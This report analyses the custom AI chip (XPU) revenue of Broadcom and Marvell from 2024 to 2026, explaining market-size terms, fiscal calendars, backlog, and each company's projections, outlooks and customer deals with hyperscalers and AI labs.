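# Broadcom and Marvell: Custom AI Chip Revenue and Market Projections

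## How custom AI chips are sold and how their revenue is counted

Broadcom and Marvell Technology are American semiconductor companies. Part of their business is helping large technology firms design and produce their own AI chips, which the firms use alongside Nvidia's chips or in place of them. Most of these customers are hyperscalers, companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta that run data centers at the largest scale.

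On its December 2024 earnings call, Broadcom (2024) reported $12.2 billion of AI revenue for fiscal 2024, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors on the call that three customers would present a market of $60 billion to $90 billion in fiscal 2027. That range is what the customers might spend, not what Broadcom expects to earn. Most of the figures that Broadcom and Marvell publish need a similar explanation before readers can compare them.

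### Merchant GPUs and XPUs

An AI accelerator is the chip that does most of the arithmetic when a company trains or runs an AI model. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) sold as merchant chips, meaning that any buyer can order the same product. Broadcom and Marvell use the term XPU for an accelerator that a supplier makes for only one customer. Custom AI chips, or ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), also include the chips that work beside the accelerator. Marvell calls these XPU-attach, and Converge Digest (2025), covering a Marvell investor event that June, gave network interface controllers, security co-processors and memory expanders as examples.

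A buyer of merchant GPUs gets a nearly finished system. Server makers build machines around Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia supplies software libraries that tune them for particular kinds of work. A buyer of XPUs has to do much of this itself. The consultancy ABI Research, in *Marvell's Custom AI Strategy Is Starting to Pay Off*, found custom chips more efficient, which matters a good deal where electricity is scarce. It also estimated that building one takes one to three years, and expected Nvidia to keep the largest share of the market. On the December 2024 call, Tan said he thought governments that build their own AI data centers would mostly buy merchant chips, because they lack the engineers to develop the hardware and especially the software that makes it usable.

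### From architecture to shipment

A custom chip program begins with the customer's engineers, who plan the architecture by working out which calculations the chip must do quickly, how much memory it needs and how thousands of copies will connect. The customer then chooses a supplier, often through competitive bids, and the industry calls being chosen a design win. Changing suppliers later takes time and money and adds risk for the customer, so a losing bidder may forgo revenue for the whole life of the product, according to Marvell's *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to the US securities regulator.

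The supplier then does the physical design, turning the customer's logic into a layout of transistors and wires that a factory can make. It also contributes circuit blocks that it has already developed and can reuse across customers. SerDes (serializer/deserializer) circuits, which move data on and off the chip at very high speed, are among the most valuable of these. Packaging is also part of the supplier's job. A large accelerator usually consists of several pieces of silicon and stacks of fast memory, mounted side by side on a base that wires them together, and getting that assembly to work is a separate specialty.

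Marvell owns no chip factories. It hires foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC to manufacture the chips it designs, and contractors to package and test them. Marvell typically places firm orders with its suppliers up to 26 weeks before it delivers to the customer, and may commit up to 52 weeks ahead to secure capacity. Occasionally it orders before the customer has placed a binding order. If the customer then changes its plans, Marvell can end up with chips it cannot sell to anyone else.

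The customer pays a one-time fee for the design work (non-recurring engineering, or NRE), in installments as the project reaches agreed milestones, and a price for each working chip. Marvell seems to count only the chip sales as revenue. According to Quartr's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) Investor Update summary* (2026), it treats the engineering fees as a reduction in its operating expenses. On that accounting, its custom chip revenue leaves out the design work under way for future chips.

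Marvell generally books chip revenue when it ships the product. Across its products, the first commercial shipments can come six months to three years after a customer selects Marvell. A design win may therefore add no revenue for a couple of years, and the customer can cancel in the meantime.

Custom work also tends to have a lower gross margin, the share of the selling price left after the cost of making the product. Marvell warns investors that this is usually true of the ASIC model. Broadcom's semiconductor gross margin fell by 2.2 percentage points to about 67% in the last quarter of fiscal 2024, which its chief financial officer, Kirsten Spears, attributed mainly to a higher proportion of XPUs. Tan responded to worries about this by saying that revenue would grow much faster than the spending needed to produce it, so operating margin, which also takes account of research and overheads,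 would improve.

### Why volume decides whether a custom chip pays

The design cost is the same whether the customer buys a thousand chips or a million. Take an invented example. A company spends $500 million designing its own accelerator, and each finished chip then costs $5,000 less than a merchant GPU that does the same work. The break-even volume is the design cost divided by the saving per chip:

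$500,000,000 ÷ $5,000 = 100,000 chips

At 20,000 chips, the company saves $100 million on purchases but is $400 million worse off overall. At a million chips, it saves $5 billion and is $4.5 billion better off. If the GPU seller cut its price by $2,500, the saving per chip would halve and the break-even volume would double to 200,000. The calculation leaves out the risk that a custom chip arrives a year late and has to compete with a newer, better GPU. It also leaves out the cost of designing a new chip for each generation.

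ABI Research concluded that Marvell could sell custom AI systems only to hyperscalers, because no other buyers order enough to lower the unit cost or secure capacity at TSMC's most advanced factories. Broadcom's three XPU customers in December 2024 were large enough. Broadcom CEO Hock Tan believed that each planned clusters of a million XPUs.

Suppliers also need to sell enough of each chip to recover their development costs. Marvell tells investors that its operating margin may fall if a product does not reach that volume. Sales also vary from quarter to quarter because there are few buyers and each installs chips in large batches.

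### Market estimates, outlooks and orders

The total addressable market (TAM) is all the spending on a category of product, whoever supplies it. Marvell has estimated the 2028 TAM for data center semiconductors at $94 billion, based on forecasts from research firms such as 650 Group and Dell'Oro. That is about a quarter higher than its estimate a year earlier. A TAM estimate is weak evidence about any one company's sales because it can change this much in a year, customers have not committed to the spending, and it doesn't show how much of that spending the company will win.

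A serviceable addressable market (SAM) is narrower than a TAM because it counts only the yearly spending that a particular supplier could compete for. Broadcom's $60 billion to $90 billion was a SAM, and Tan stressed that it covered only three existing customers. He told analysts that he had no clear picture of the TAM because he worked from what individual customers told him about their plans. That makes Broadcom's SAM better informed than one based on industry forecasts. But those plans can change, and some of the money may go to a rival supplier or stay with the customer. Tan would not give a figure for the share he expected to win.

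An outlook is a company's own statement of the revenue it expects in a coming period, and its reliability depends heavily on how far away that period is. An outlook for a single quarter can be very accurate. Marvell reported revenue of $3.16 billion for the third quarter of its fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Marvell Q3 Revenue Hits Record $3.16 Billion* (2026), against an outlook centered on $3.15 billion with a stated range of 5%. Marvell orders from its suppliers so early that much of a quarter's product is probably already being made when the company gives its outlook, which makes revenue easier to predict.

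Longer-term forecasts have less evidence behind them. In August 2026, Marvell said it expected data center revenue to grow more than 60% in fiscal 2028, which had not yet begun. It also said it was still securing additional supply amid industry-wide shortages. Broadcom was more cautious in December 2024, giving an outlook for only one quarter. When an analyst pressed for the rest of the year, Tan declined to give one.

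Bookings are the orders for specific products that a company receives in a period, and backlog is all the orders it has not yet delivered. In December 2025 Broadcom had an AI backlog of more than $73 billion, which Tan expected to deliver over the next 18 months, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. He asked listeners not to treat this as a forecast of revenue for those 18 months, because he expected more orders to arrive and ship in the same period, which would make the backlog closer to a minimum.

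Revenue could still fall below that floor. Marvell sells mostly through purchase orders, and it reports that some customers have canceled or deferred orders at short notice without a significant penalty. It adds that customers whose contracts forbid cancellation may not honor those contracts. Broadcom's terms may be stricter, but it is awkward for a supplier to sue a hyperscaler that accounts for a large part of its sales. Marvell does not disclose the value of undelivered orders under contracts of a year or less, so outsiders cannot check its outlook the same way.

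Revenue is the most reliable of these measures because the supplier has already shipped the chips, but it does not show that anyone has started using them. Marvell notes that in the last few years some customers built up excess inventory and then delayed further purchases.

### What each company counts

Broadcom's AI revenue combines sales of XPUs and AI networking chips, the switches and related parts that carry data between accelerators. Broadcom (2025) described the two sources as custom AI accelerators and Ethernet AI switches. Ethernet is an open standard, and a switch can connect Nvidia's GPUs as readily as XPUs. Broadcom's AI revenue therefore includes networking chips used with other firms' accelerators, sold to customers who may never buy an XPU. Its XPU sales in fiscal 2024 were thus lower than its total AI revenue of $12.2 billion.

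Broadcom's revenue labels have not always been clear. On the December 2024 call, Tan said that "AI networking" made up 76% of the company's $4.5 billion in quarterly networking revenue, and an analyst from the bank Jefferies replied that he could not get the math to work. Broadcom seems to have counted XPUs as networking at the time. That 76% comes to $3.4 billion, not far from the quarter's total AI revenue of $3.7 billion, and Tan named XPU shipments as one reason for the growth. On the same call, Broadcom said it would from then on split its semiconductor outlook into AI and non-AI.

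On the same call, Broadcom estimated that networking made up 5% to 10% of the silicon content of an AI cluster, and that this would rise to 15% to 20% in clusters of 500,000 to a million accelerators. These are shares of what a customer spends on one cluster. Networking's share of Broadcom's AI revenue can be higher, because the company also sells switches for clusters in which it supplies no XPUs.

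Marvell's headline figure, data center revenue, is a broader category than Broadcom's AI revenue. It came to $6.1 billion in fiscal 2026, or 74% of the company's sales. Marvell attributed that year's growth to interconnect, switching and storage products and to custom chips. Some of these go into ordinary servers and storage systems that have little to do with AI. In a May 2026 filing, Marvell said that optical interconnect, which carries data between machines as light, made up roughly half of data center revenue, and custom silicon about a quarter. If custom silicon had the same share across fiscal 2026, its revenue was roughly $1.5 billion.

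The estimate can only be rough because Marvell doesn't report custom chip revenue separately. Its annual report breaks revenue down by end market, shipping destination and customer type, and the company acknowledges that its sorting of products into end markets is "inherently subjective". Custom revenue includes XPU-attach chips as well as XPUs, and in its market estimates Marvell uses "XPU" for custom general-purpose processors (CPUs) as well as AI accelerators.

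In fiscal 2025, Marvell gave a customer a warrant, a right to buy up to 4.2 million Marvell shares at a fixed price. The customer earns most of the warrant by buying Marvell products, and Marvell subtracts the warrant's value from revenue as the purchases come in. Marvell valued the whole warrant at $227.6 million, spread over about five years, so the effect on any single year's revenue is small.

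Broadcom and Marvell do not publish directly comparable figures. Comparing Broadcom's AI revenue with Marvell's custom chip revenue overstates the gap between them, because only Broadcom's figure includes networking. Using Marvell's data center revenue instead understates the gap, because that figure includes storage and other products for ordinary computing.

### The fiscal calendars

The two companies' fiscal years also cover different months. Broadcom's ends around the start of November and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Its fiscal 2025 ended on 2 November 2025, according to the cover of its *Form 10-K* (2025). Marvell's fiscal year ends on the Saturday nearest 31 January, so eleven months of its fiscal 2028 fall in 2027.

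| Calendar year that holds most of it | Broadcom | Marvell |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Fiscal 2024, to early November 2024 | Fiscal 2025, to 1 February 2025 |
| 2025 | Fiscal 2025, to 2 November 2025 | Fiscal 2026, to 31 January 2026 |
| 2026 | Fiscal 2026, to about 1 November 2026 | Fiscal 2027, to 30 January 2027 |
| 2027 | Fiscal 2027, to about 31 October 2027 | Fiscal 2028, to 29 January 2028 |

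Broadcom's fiscal 2027, the year of the $60 billion to $90 billion projection, most closely matches Marvell's fiscal 2028, which overlaps it by about nine months. Marvell's fiscal 2027 overlaps it by only three months.

Both companies add an extra week every few years to keep their fiscal years aligned with the calendar. Marvell's fiscal 2024 had 53 weeks, and the first quarter of Broadcom's fiscal 2024 had 14 weeks instead of 13, which added nearly 8% to the quarter's selling time. Backlog is not tied to fiscal years. Tan's 18-month period for the $73 billion backlog runs from December 2025 to about June 2027, covering most of Broadcom's fiscal 2026 and a little over half of fiscal 2027.

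## Broadcom's $60 to 90 billion projection of December 2024 and its results since

Broadcom's AI revenue more than tripled in fiscal 2024 to $12.2 billion, or 41% of its semiconductor sales. Revenue from its other chips fell to $17.8 billion. Tan expected that business to recover by only a few percent a year, so almost all semiconductor growth would have to come from AI. On the call of 12 December 2024, he gave investors a view of the AI market three years ahead, a step he described as unprecedented for the company.

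### What Tan projected

The $60 billion to $90 billion range was based on three customers, each of which planned several generations of chips. Tan believed that in 2027 each would connect a million XPUs in a single network so that they could work together on one large model.

An analyst from the research firm Melius asked whether the range was a running total through 2027. According to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Tan replied that it was one year's spending, though he said the milestone might slip slightly into 2028. Tan expected networking's share to be 15% to 20% in clusters this large, which would be $9 billion to $18 billion of the total.

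Two more hyperscalers had chosen Broadcom to develop their XPUs, but Tan left them out of the range. He thought both could produce revenue before 2027 and that the market would then be much larger. The Melius analyst asked whether each might add another $20 billion to $30 billion, the average for the existing three. Tan thought at least one might be that big, but asked investors not to add either to the total yet.

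Tan did not name any of the three customers, but the press generally took them to be Google, Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Google was the safest guess, because it had been using its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), for most of a decade.

### What the range implied for prices and for Broadcom

Three clusters of a million XPUs contain three million chips, so the range can be turned into a rough price:

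$60 billion ÷ 3 million = $20,000 per XPU

$90 billion ÷ 3 million = $30,000 per XPU

These prices include networking. Without it, each XPU would cost between about $16,000 (if networking is 20% of the lower price) and $25,500 (if it is 15% of the higher price). This calculation assumes that each customer buys its whole cluster within the year and buys nothing else. If a customer had already installed a third of its cluster in 2026, the same spending would cover fewer chips, so the implied price would be higher.

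Estimating Broadcom's own revenue also requires an assumption about its market share. Asked by Vivek Arya of Bank of America about the size of the same market in 2024, Tan estimated $15 billion to $20 billion. Broadcom's $12.2 billion was about 70% of the midpoint, $17.5 billion. If it kept that share in 2027, its revenue would be about $52 billion at the projection's midpoint of $75 billion. Vijay Rakesh of the bank Mizuho made a similar calculation during the call and suggested about $50 billion to Tan, who said he did not have a clear enough view to confirm it.

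The $50 billion was therefore an analyst's figure, not a Broadcom target. It is also imprecise. If we use the ends of both ranges instead of the midpoints, Broadcom's share in 2024 was between 61% and 81%, and its revenue in fiscal 2027 could be between $37 billion and $73 billion. Even the 70% share is probably too high, because Broadcom's $12.2 billion included networking chips sold to other buyers, whereas Tan's base covered only the three customers.

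### A fourth customer in 2025

Broadcom's AI revenue rose by about 65% in fiscal 2025, to $20 billion. In June 2025 Tan expected it to keep growing by 50% to 60% in fiscal 2026, which would have brought it to a little over $30 billion that year.

Tan changed his mind within three months. One of the prospects had become the fourth XPU customer by placing more than $10 billion of production orders for racks of AI equipment built on Broadcom's chips. He told analysts that fiscal 2026 would now be materially better, partly because the first three customers were also ordering more. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) for that September call, he also confirmed that the existing customers still planned for a million XPUs each.

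On the December 2025 call, Tan identified the new customer as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and disclosed a further order of $11 billion. Together the two orders were worth slightly more than Broadcom's AI revenue for fiscal 2025. Both were for Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU. Because Anthropic was buying a chip designed for Google directly from Broadcom, its demand is harder to separate from Google's.

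OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had joined that autumn, agreeing with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of computing capacity between 2026 and 2029, according to Morningstar's *Broadcom*. AI companies now commonly measure planned capacity by the electrical power it needs, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### Results and outlooks to December 2026

In March 2026 Tan told investors to expect more than $100 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027. This forecast covered Broadcom's own sales and exceeded the top of the 2024 range. He repeated it in June and raised it to about $115 billion in September, when he also gave a first figure for fiscal 2028.

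| Period | Broadcom's AI revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $3.8 billion | Result |
| Fiscal 2024 | $12.2 billion | Result, December 2024 |
| Fiscal 2025 | $20 billion | Result, December 2025 |
| First quarter of fiscal 2026, to 1 February 2026 | about $8.4 billion | Result, March 2026 |
| Second quarter, to 3 May 2026 | $10.8 billion | Result, June 2026 |
| Third quarter, to 2 August 2026 | $16.7 billion | Result, September 2026 |
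| Fourth quarter, to 1 November 2026 | $21.7 billion | Outlook, September 2026 |
| Fiscal 2026 | $58 billion | Outlook, September 2026 (June: $56 billion) |
| Fiscal 2027 | about $115 billion | Outlook, September 2026 (March: more than $100 billion) |
| Fiscal 2028 | $230 billion | Outlook, September 2026 |

Broadcom will report its fiscal 2026 figure on 9 December 2026. The $58 billion is unlikely to be far off, since it already includes results for three of the four quarters and the company's recent quarterly outlooks have been slightly low. For example, it expected $16 billion for the third quarter and reported $16.7 billion (Broadcom, 2026). If the outlook holds, Broadcom will have passed the $52 billion implied by the 2024 projection a year early.

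Most of the recent acceleration came from XPUs. Their revenue nearly doubled from about $6.5 billion in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 to $12.2 billion in the third, as much as Broadcom's AI revenue for all of fiscal 2024. Networking made up almost 40% of AI revenue in the second quarter, or a little over $4 billion. In the third quarter XPUs made up 73%, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, which leaves about $4.5 billion for networking.

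Broadcom booked more than $30 billion of AI orders in the second quarter and shipped $10.8 billion, so its backlog rose by about $20 billion. Some of that increase reflected earlier ordering rather than extra demand. Tan explained in June that customers were ordering earlier because they had to line up memory, electricity and buildings, and that many of the orders were not for immediate delivery. As a result, Broadcom could see demand into 2028, compared with only as far as 2027 three months earlier. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan asked whether the backlog through the end of fiscal 2027 had reached $200 billion. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan does not confirm that figure and repeats his outlook of more than $100 billion for the year.

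### The customers behind the outlooks

By June 2026 Broadcom was reporting six core XPU customers. It has named four of them and told investors how much capacity most of them plan to install.

| Customer | Agreement | Planned capacity or orders |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Long-term agreement, April 2026, for several generations of TPUs and for AI networking | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year; no gigawatts disclosed |
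| Anthropic | Orders of $10 billion and $11 billion in 2025; further agreement, April 2026 | 1 gigawatt in 2026, 5 more in 2027 and 10 more in 2028 |
| OpenAI | Agreement of autumn 2025 for 10 gigawatts by 2029 | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 and more than 5 in 2028 |
| Meta | Agreement, April 2026, for several generations of its MTIA accelerator | 3 gigawatts through 2028 |
| Two unnamed customers | Purchase orders | $6 billion ordered by June 2026; shipments from late 2026 |

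Some of these plans are firmer than others. OpenAI has a contractual commitment for its 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, and Meta had ordered the first of its 3 gigawatts by June. For Anthropic's and OpenAI's much larger deployments in 2028, Tan said only that Broadcom had "line of sight". Broadcom is helping to arrange the outside financing those two companies need for their purchases.

Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027, and OpenAI the second largest in 2028, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the September call. Neither was an XPU customer when Tan made his projection. Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeño, only in the third quarter of fiscal 2026.

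Google's purchases should keep growing too, though Broadcom will not get all of them. Tan acknowledged in June that Google would want more than one supplier, and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek is working on another version of the eighth-generation TPU. The press has also reported cuts in Google's orders. Tan described Google's commitment under the April agreement as very substantial, but he did not give its value or say whether it guaranteed Broadcom a specific share.

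### How the outlooks relate to the gigawatts

In September, Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein added up the customers' plans and got roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Broadcom's outlooks for the two years total $345 billion, or $11.5 billion per gigawatt. That is less than the $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt that Broadcom used to cite, according to another analyst in June. At the earlier rate, 10 gigawatts would bring in at least $150 billion in 2027.

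Tan gave two explanations that don't fit together very well. The first was that not all 30 gigawatts would be operating within the two fiscal years, because customers have to finish the data centers first. Broadcom had allowed for this in its outlook. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reported that he was still confident of shipping about $350 billion of AI chips over the period. But if the outlook covers fewer than 30 gigawatts, Broadcom is earning more than $11.5 billion per gigawatt. In his second explanation, however, Tan seemed to accept Rasgon's low figure as evidence that an XPU costs less than half as much as a GPU.

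Broadcom's outlook for fiscal 2027 looks achievable. Four quarters at the fourth-quarter revenue of $21.7 billion would total about $87 billion, so the company needs to average about a third more per quarter. Broadcom says it has secured enough supply for $115 billion in revenue and that demand exceeds that amount. A factory in Singapore, due to start during the year, should ease a shortage of substrates, the bases on which chips are mounted.

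The $230 billion figure for fiscal 2028 depends much more on future events. Broadcom says it has secured supply for that year too, but the chips are of little use until customers have the buildings and power to run them. The company does not plan to update either figure every quarter, so investors may not learn promptly if a large project falls behind.

Broadcom's past outlooks have mostly been too low. Tan's June 2025 comments implied a little over $30 billion for fiscal 2026, and the company now expects almost twice that. But demand was rising throughout this period, so the record is weak evidence of how accurate the outlooks would be if a major customer cut back.

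### Comparing $115 billion with $60 billion to $90 billion

Broadcom's expected revenue of $115 billion is $25 billion above the top of its 2024 range, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The range was three customers' projected spending with all suppliers, while the $115 billion is Broadcom's own revenue, from six main customers and from networking sales to other companies.

If XPUs keep the 73% share they had in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, they will bring in about $84 billion of the $115 billion, and networking will bring in the rest. A similar split is a reasonable assumption because Tan expects networking to grow as fast as XPUs over the next few years. With the second quarter's split, XPUs would bring in about $69 billion. The XPU part of the 2024 range was roughly $48 billion to $77 billion, so on the 73% estimate Broadcom alone would sell more XPUs, by value, than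 Tan had expected the three customers to buy from all suppliers.

Much of this comes from customers outside the original three. Anthropic and OpenAI account for 6.3 of the roughly 10 gigawatts planned for 2027. If XPU revenue were proportional to gigawatts, they would provide about $53 billion of the $84 billion, leaving $31 billion for Google, Meta and the two unnamed customers. That is well below the low end of the XPU range for 2024. It gives no sign that the original customers' demand has exceeded the projection, though it would not prove the projection too high, since Google and the others can also buy from other suppliers.

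The answer changes if Anthropic's chips count as part of Google's program. They are TPUs, which Google rents to other companies through its cloud business, so Google's 2024 plans may have included some capacity for customers such as Anthropic. Adding Anthropic's 5 gigawatts back brings the total to about $73 billion, near the top of the XPU range. These estimates are rough because the gigawatts may not match Broadcom's fiscal year and revenue per gigawatt differs between chips.

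Broadcom does not publish the figures that would settle the matter, such as AI revenue by customer or separate networking chip sales for XPU and GPU clusters. It has not identified the two unnamed customers, so outsiders cannot tell whether either is the third customer of 2024.

Tan said in June 2026 that XPUs were becoming much more expensive as each one included more silicon and memory. Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, gave the growing memory content as one reason for the company's lower gross margin. Some of the increase in XPU revenue therefore pays for memory that Broadcom buys from other manufacturers, so a dollar of XPU revenue in 2027 may represent less of Broadcom's own work than it did in 2024.

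## Marvell's custom chips for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, 2024 to 2026

Marvell's custom chip business is newer and far smaller than Broadcom's. It brought in almost no revenue until fiscal 2025, when its first large chip programs reached volume production. In 2026 the company was forecasting more than $10 billion a year in custom revenue by fiscal 2029. Investors have argued mostly about whether the customers for those first chips are staying with Marvell for the next ones.

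### The market Marvell set out to win

At an investor event in April 2024, Marvell estimated that the market for the kinds of data center chips it sells would reach about $75 billion in 2028. In June 2025 it raised the estimate to $94 billion. That included $55.4 billion for custom computing, made up of $40.8 billion for XPUs and $14.6 billion for XPU-attach chips. Marvell was aiming for 20% of the whole market, or $18.8 billion a year, about three times its data center revenue in fiscal 2026.

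Marvell's estimate already looked low compared with Broadcom's. Excluding networking, Tan's projection six months earlier implied that three customers would spend roughly $48 billion to $77 billion on XPUs in fiscal 2027, more than Marvell expected all buyers to spend on them in 2028. If the market turns out much bigger than $94 billion, Marvell could reach $18.8 billion in revenue and still fall well short of a 20% share.

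Marvell also said customers had awarded it 18 custom projects. Twelve were for the four major hyperscalers (three XPUs and nine attach chips) and six were for newer AI companies (two XPUs and four attach chips). This count gives a small memory controller the same weight as a flagship accelerator. Thirteen of the projects were attach chips, which made up only about a quarter of Marvell's estimate for custom computing.

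None of the 18 would bring in revenue until Marvell shipped the chip. At the June event, Marvell also estimated possible lifetime revenue, meaning everything a chip would earn over all its years on sale, of $75 billion from more than 50 other opportunities. (The match with its 2024 market estimate is a coincidence.) This revenue was even less certain because Marvell had yet to win the contracts.

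### Amazon and the later Trainium chips

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has its own line of accelerators called Trainium. Analysts and the press generally identify the second generation, Trainium 2, as Marvell's first big XPU program, though Marvell avoids naming the customers for particular chips. On Marvell's call of 3 December 2024, Harlan Sur of JPMorgan asked about an AI training chip for a large cloud customer that had announced the chip's successor that day. His description fits Trainium 2, because AWS had just unveiled Trainium 3.

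Custom chips were then driving much of Marvell's growth. Data center revenue nearly doubled in a year to $1.1 billion for the quarter, according to the Equibles transcript, and chief executive Matt Murphy mainly credited custom AI chips. These chips had more than 100 billion transistors each, and the first version manufactured was good enough for volume production. Marvell's gross margin was slightly below its outlook because custom chips sold better than expected.

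The day before the call, Marvell and AWS had announced a five-year agreement covering several generations of products, including custom AI chips, Ethernet switches, optical modules and the signal processors used in optical and copper cables. Murphy expected business between the two companies to increase significantly but gave no dollar figure. He did not say that Marvell would design each new Trainium. The agreement is broad enough that Amazon could buy a great deal from Marvell and still have another company design its next accelerator.

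By December 2025 some analysts believed Marvell had lost work on Amazon's Trainium chips. Cody Acree of the brokerage Benchmark downgraded Marvell's shares that month, saying he was convinced it had lost both Trainium 3 and Trainium 4 to Alchip, a Taiwanese chip design company.

Murphy answered on the March 2026 call, without mentioning Amazon or Alchip. He told investors that Marvell was moving its "lead XPU program" to the next generation and had purchase orders for all the revenue it forecast from that generation in fiscal 2027. Production was already increasing. He expected the program to keep growing in fiscal 2028 and said Marvell was deeply engaged on the generation after that.

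If the lead program is Trainium, those orders are good evidence against a complete loss. They don't rule out a partial loss, since a customer can split a chip generation between suppliers or have each design a different version of the chip. Being "deeply engaged" on a later generation is also a weaker claim than having won it.

Marvell's own forecast partly supported the doubters. The company expected custom revenue to grow a little over 20% in fiscal 2027, compared with 40% for data center revenue as a whole. Some of the custom growth was to come from several new attach chips, so the lead XPU would contribute less of it. However, a changeover between chip generations could also explain one slow year.

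Amazon has remained a customer for other products. In December 2025 Marvell gave it a warrant for up to 1,045,171 shares, which Amazon earns by buying "photonic fabric" products through 2030. These are optical links from Celestial AI, which Marvell was acquiring. They can go inside the same package as an XPU. Amazon could buy them even for an XPU that another firm designed, so the warrant is weak evidence of which firm has the Trainium design work.

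### Microsoft's Maia and the reported talks with Broadcom

Microsoft introduced its first Maia accelerator in 2023. On the December 2024 call, Murphy mentioned a third major custom-chip customer whose chip was still to come. Analysts generally took the customer to be Microsoft and the chip to be a later version of Maia.

In December 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that Microsoft was discussing future custom chips with Broadcom and might move the work from Marvell. These talks would not necessarily affect a chip that Marvell was already developing. Broadcom has not named Microsoft as an XPU customer, but it has yet to name two of its six core customers.

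In March 2026, Murphy again did not name the customer. He said a new XPU for a "Tier 1" customer, meaning one of the largest buyers, was progressing well through development. Marvell had "firm volume requirements" for all of fiscal 2028 and was planning for high-volume manufacturing. Murphy had spoken of purchase orders for the lead program, so "requirements" may mean that this customer had stated its needs but not yet placed orders. If this chip is a Maia, Marvell should be supplying Microsoft until at least early 2028, regardless of the outcome of any talks with Broadcom.

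### Custom revenue in fiscal 2026

Murphy also said on that call that custom revenue was $1.5 billion in fiscal 2026, double the year before. This is the best available figure for the business, and it was about a quarter of data center revenue.

Custom revenue doubled in fiscal 2026 partly because it was the first full year of volume shipments for Marvell's first large programs, which had begun in the second half of fiscal 2025. Custom revenue in fiscal 2025 was about $750 million. If nearly all of that came in the second half, revenue was already running at about $1.5 billion a year when fiscal 2026 began, and it needed little further growth to double.

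Marvell held its next results call on 27 May (Marvell, 2026). According to the investment site Rallies, the company now expected custom revenue to exceed $10 billion by fiscal 2029, nearly seven times the fiscal 2026 figure. Marvell had already said that two kinds of attach chip, network interface cards and memory expanders, would bring in more than $2 billion in fiscal 2029. Customers were buying the expanders partly because memory was scarce, and they could use them to pair older memory chips with new processors.

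### The Google agreement of July 2026

SiliconANGLE described Marvell as a longstanding partner of Google that helped design parts of its TPUs. Google and Marvell signed a much larger agreement on 29 July 2026, and on 18 August Marvell issued Google a warrant for up to 58,970,907 shares at $206.58 each. That is about 14 times as many shares as in the customer warrant of fiscal 2025.

Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, names Google LLC as the customer. The agreement covers accelerators for inference (running AI models that have already been trained), storage controllers, network interface controllers, memory interface controllers and chips that compute close to memory. Marvell describes all of them as attaching to the "TPU ecosystem". Most are XPU-attach chips by this definition, and nothing in the description indicates that Marvell will supply the main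 TPU.

Google receives about 1.4 million of the shares over the first year simply with the passage of time. It earns the rest in 240 equal portions, one for each $500 million of custom revenue that it brings Marvell between August 2026 and the end of fiscal 2033:

240 × $500 million = $120 billion

The widely reported figure of $120 billion is the amount of revenue at which Google would have earned the whole warrant. Google has not promised to spend that much, and Marvell calls the purchases "discretionary".

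The warrant works like a volume discount whose size depends on Marvell's share price. Each portion is about 240,000 shares. If the shares trade at $306.58, or $100 above the fixed price, a portion is worth $24 million to Google, a discount of just under 5% on $500 million of chips. If they trade at or below $206.58, Google would gain nothing by exercising it. This gives Google a reason to choose Marvell over a rival with a similar offer, but a 5% discount probably wouldn't make up for a late or slow chip.

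An even split of $120 billion over six and a half years would be about $18.5 billion a year. Marvell's total revenue in fiscal 2027 should be about $12 billion, so Google would have to make most of its purchases toward the end of the period. SiliconANGLE reported that some analysts on the August call wanted to know why the agreement was not adding more to fiscal 2028 revenue. One likely reason is that fiscal 2028 ends 18 months after the companies signed, and a new chip can take longer than that to start shipping.

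### How the outlook for fiscal 2028 rose

Marvell raised its outlook for total fiscal 2028 revenue five times in a year.

| Date of outlook | Total revenue expected in fiscal 2028 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about $13 billion | |
| March 2026 | about $15 billion | $2 billion |
| May 2026 | $16.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| August 2026 | about $18 billion | $1.5 billion |
| October 2026 | about $20 billion | $2 billion |
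| December 2026 | more than $22 billion | $2 billion or more |

Marvell gave the October figure at an investor day in New York. Analysts had expected $18.2 billion, according to *Marvell raises 2028 revenue forecast on strong AI data center demand* (2026), a Reuters story published by KSL. Marvell also forecast revenue of $70 billion to $90 billion for fiscal 2031. The four analysts with published estimates for that year had predicted an average of $46.85 billion, about 59% of the midpoint of Marvell's range.

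Marvell's results during 2026 made its nearer targets more believable. *Marvell revenue climbs 37% to a record US$2.74 billion* (Hsiao, 2026), in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, reported data center revenue of $2.17 billion for the quarter to 1 August, or 79% of the company's total. In the following quarter, which Marvell reported on 1 December, data center revenue rose to $2.65 billion, up 75% from a year earlier and 84% of the total. Marvell expects total revenue of $3.9 billion in the quarter to January 2027, with data center revenue more than doubling from a year earlier, according to *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)Q3营收超31亿美元创历史新高 数据中心业务收入同比大增75%* (金融界, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

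That would bring fiscal 2027 revenue to about $12.2 billion, compared with the "approaching $11 billion" that Murphy had forecast in March. Reaching $22 billion in fiscal 2028 would be harder. Four quarters at $3.9 billion would total $15.6 billion, so Marvell would have to average about 40% more per quarter.

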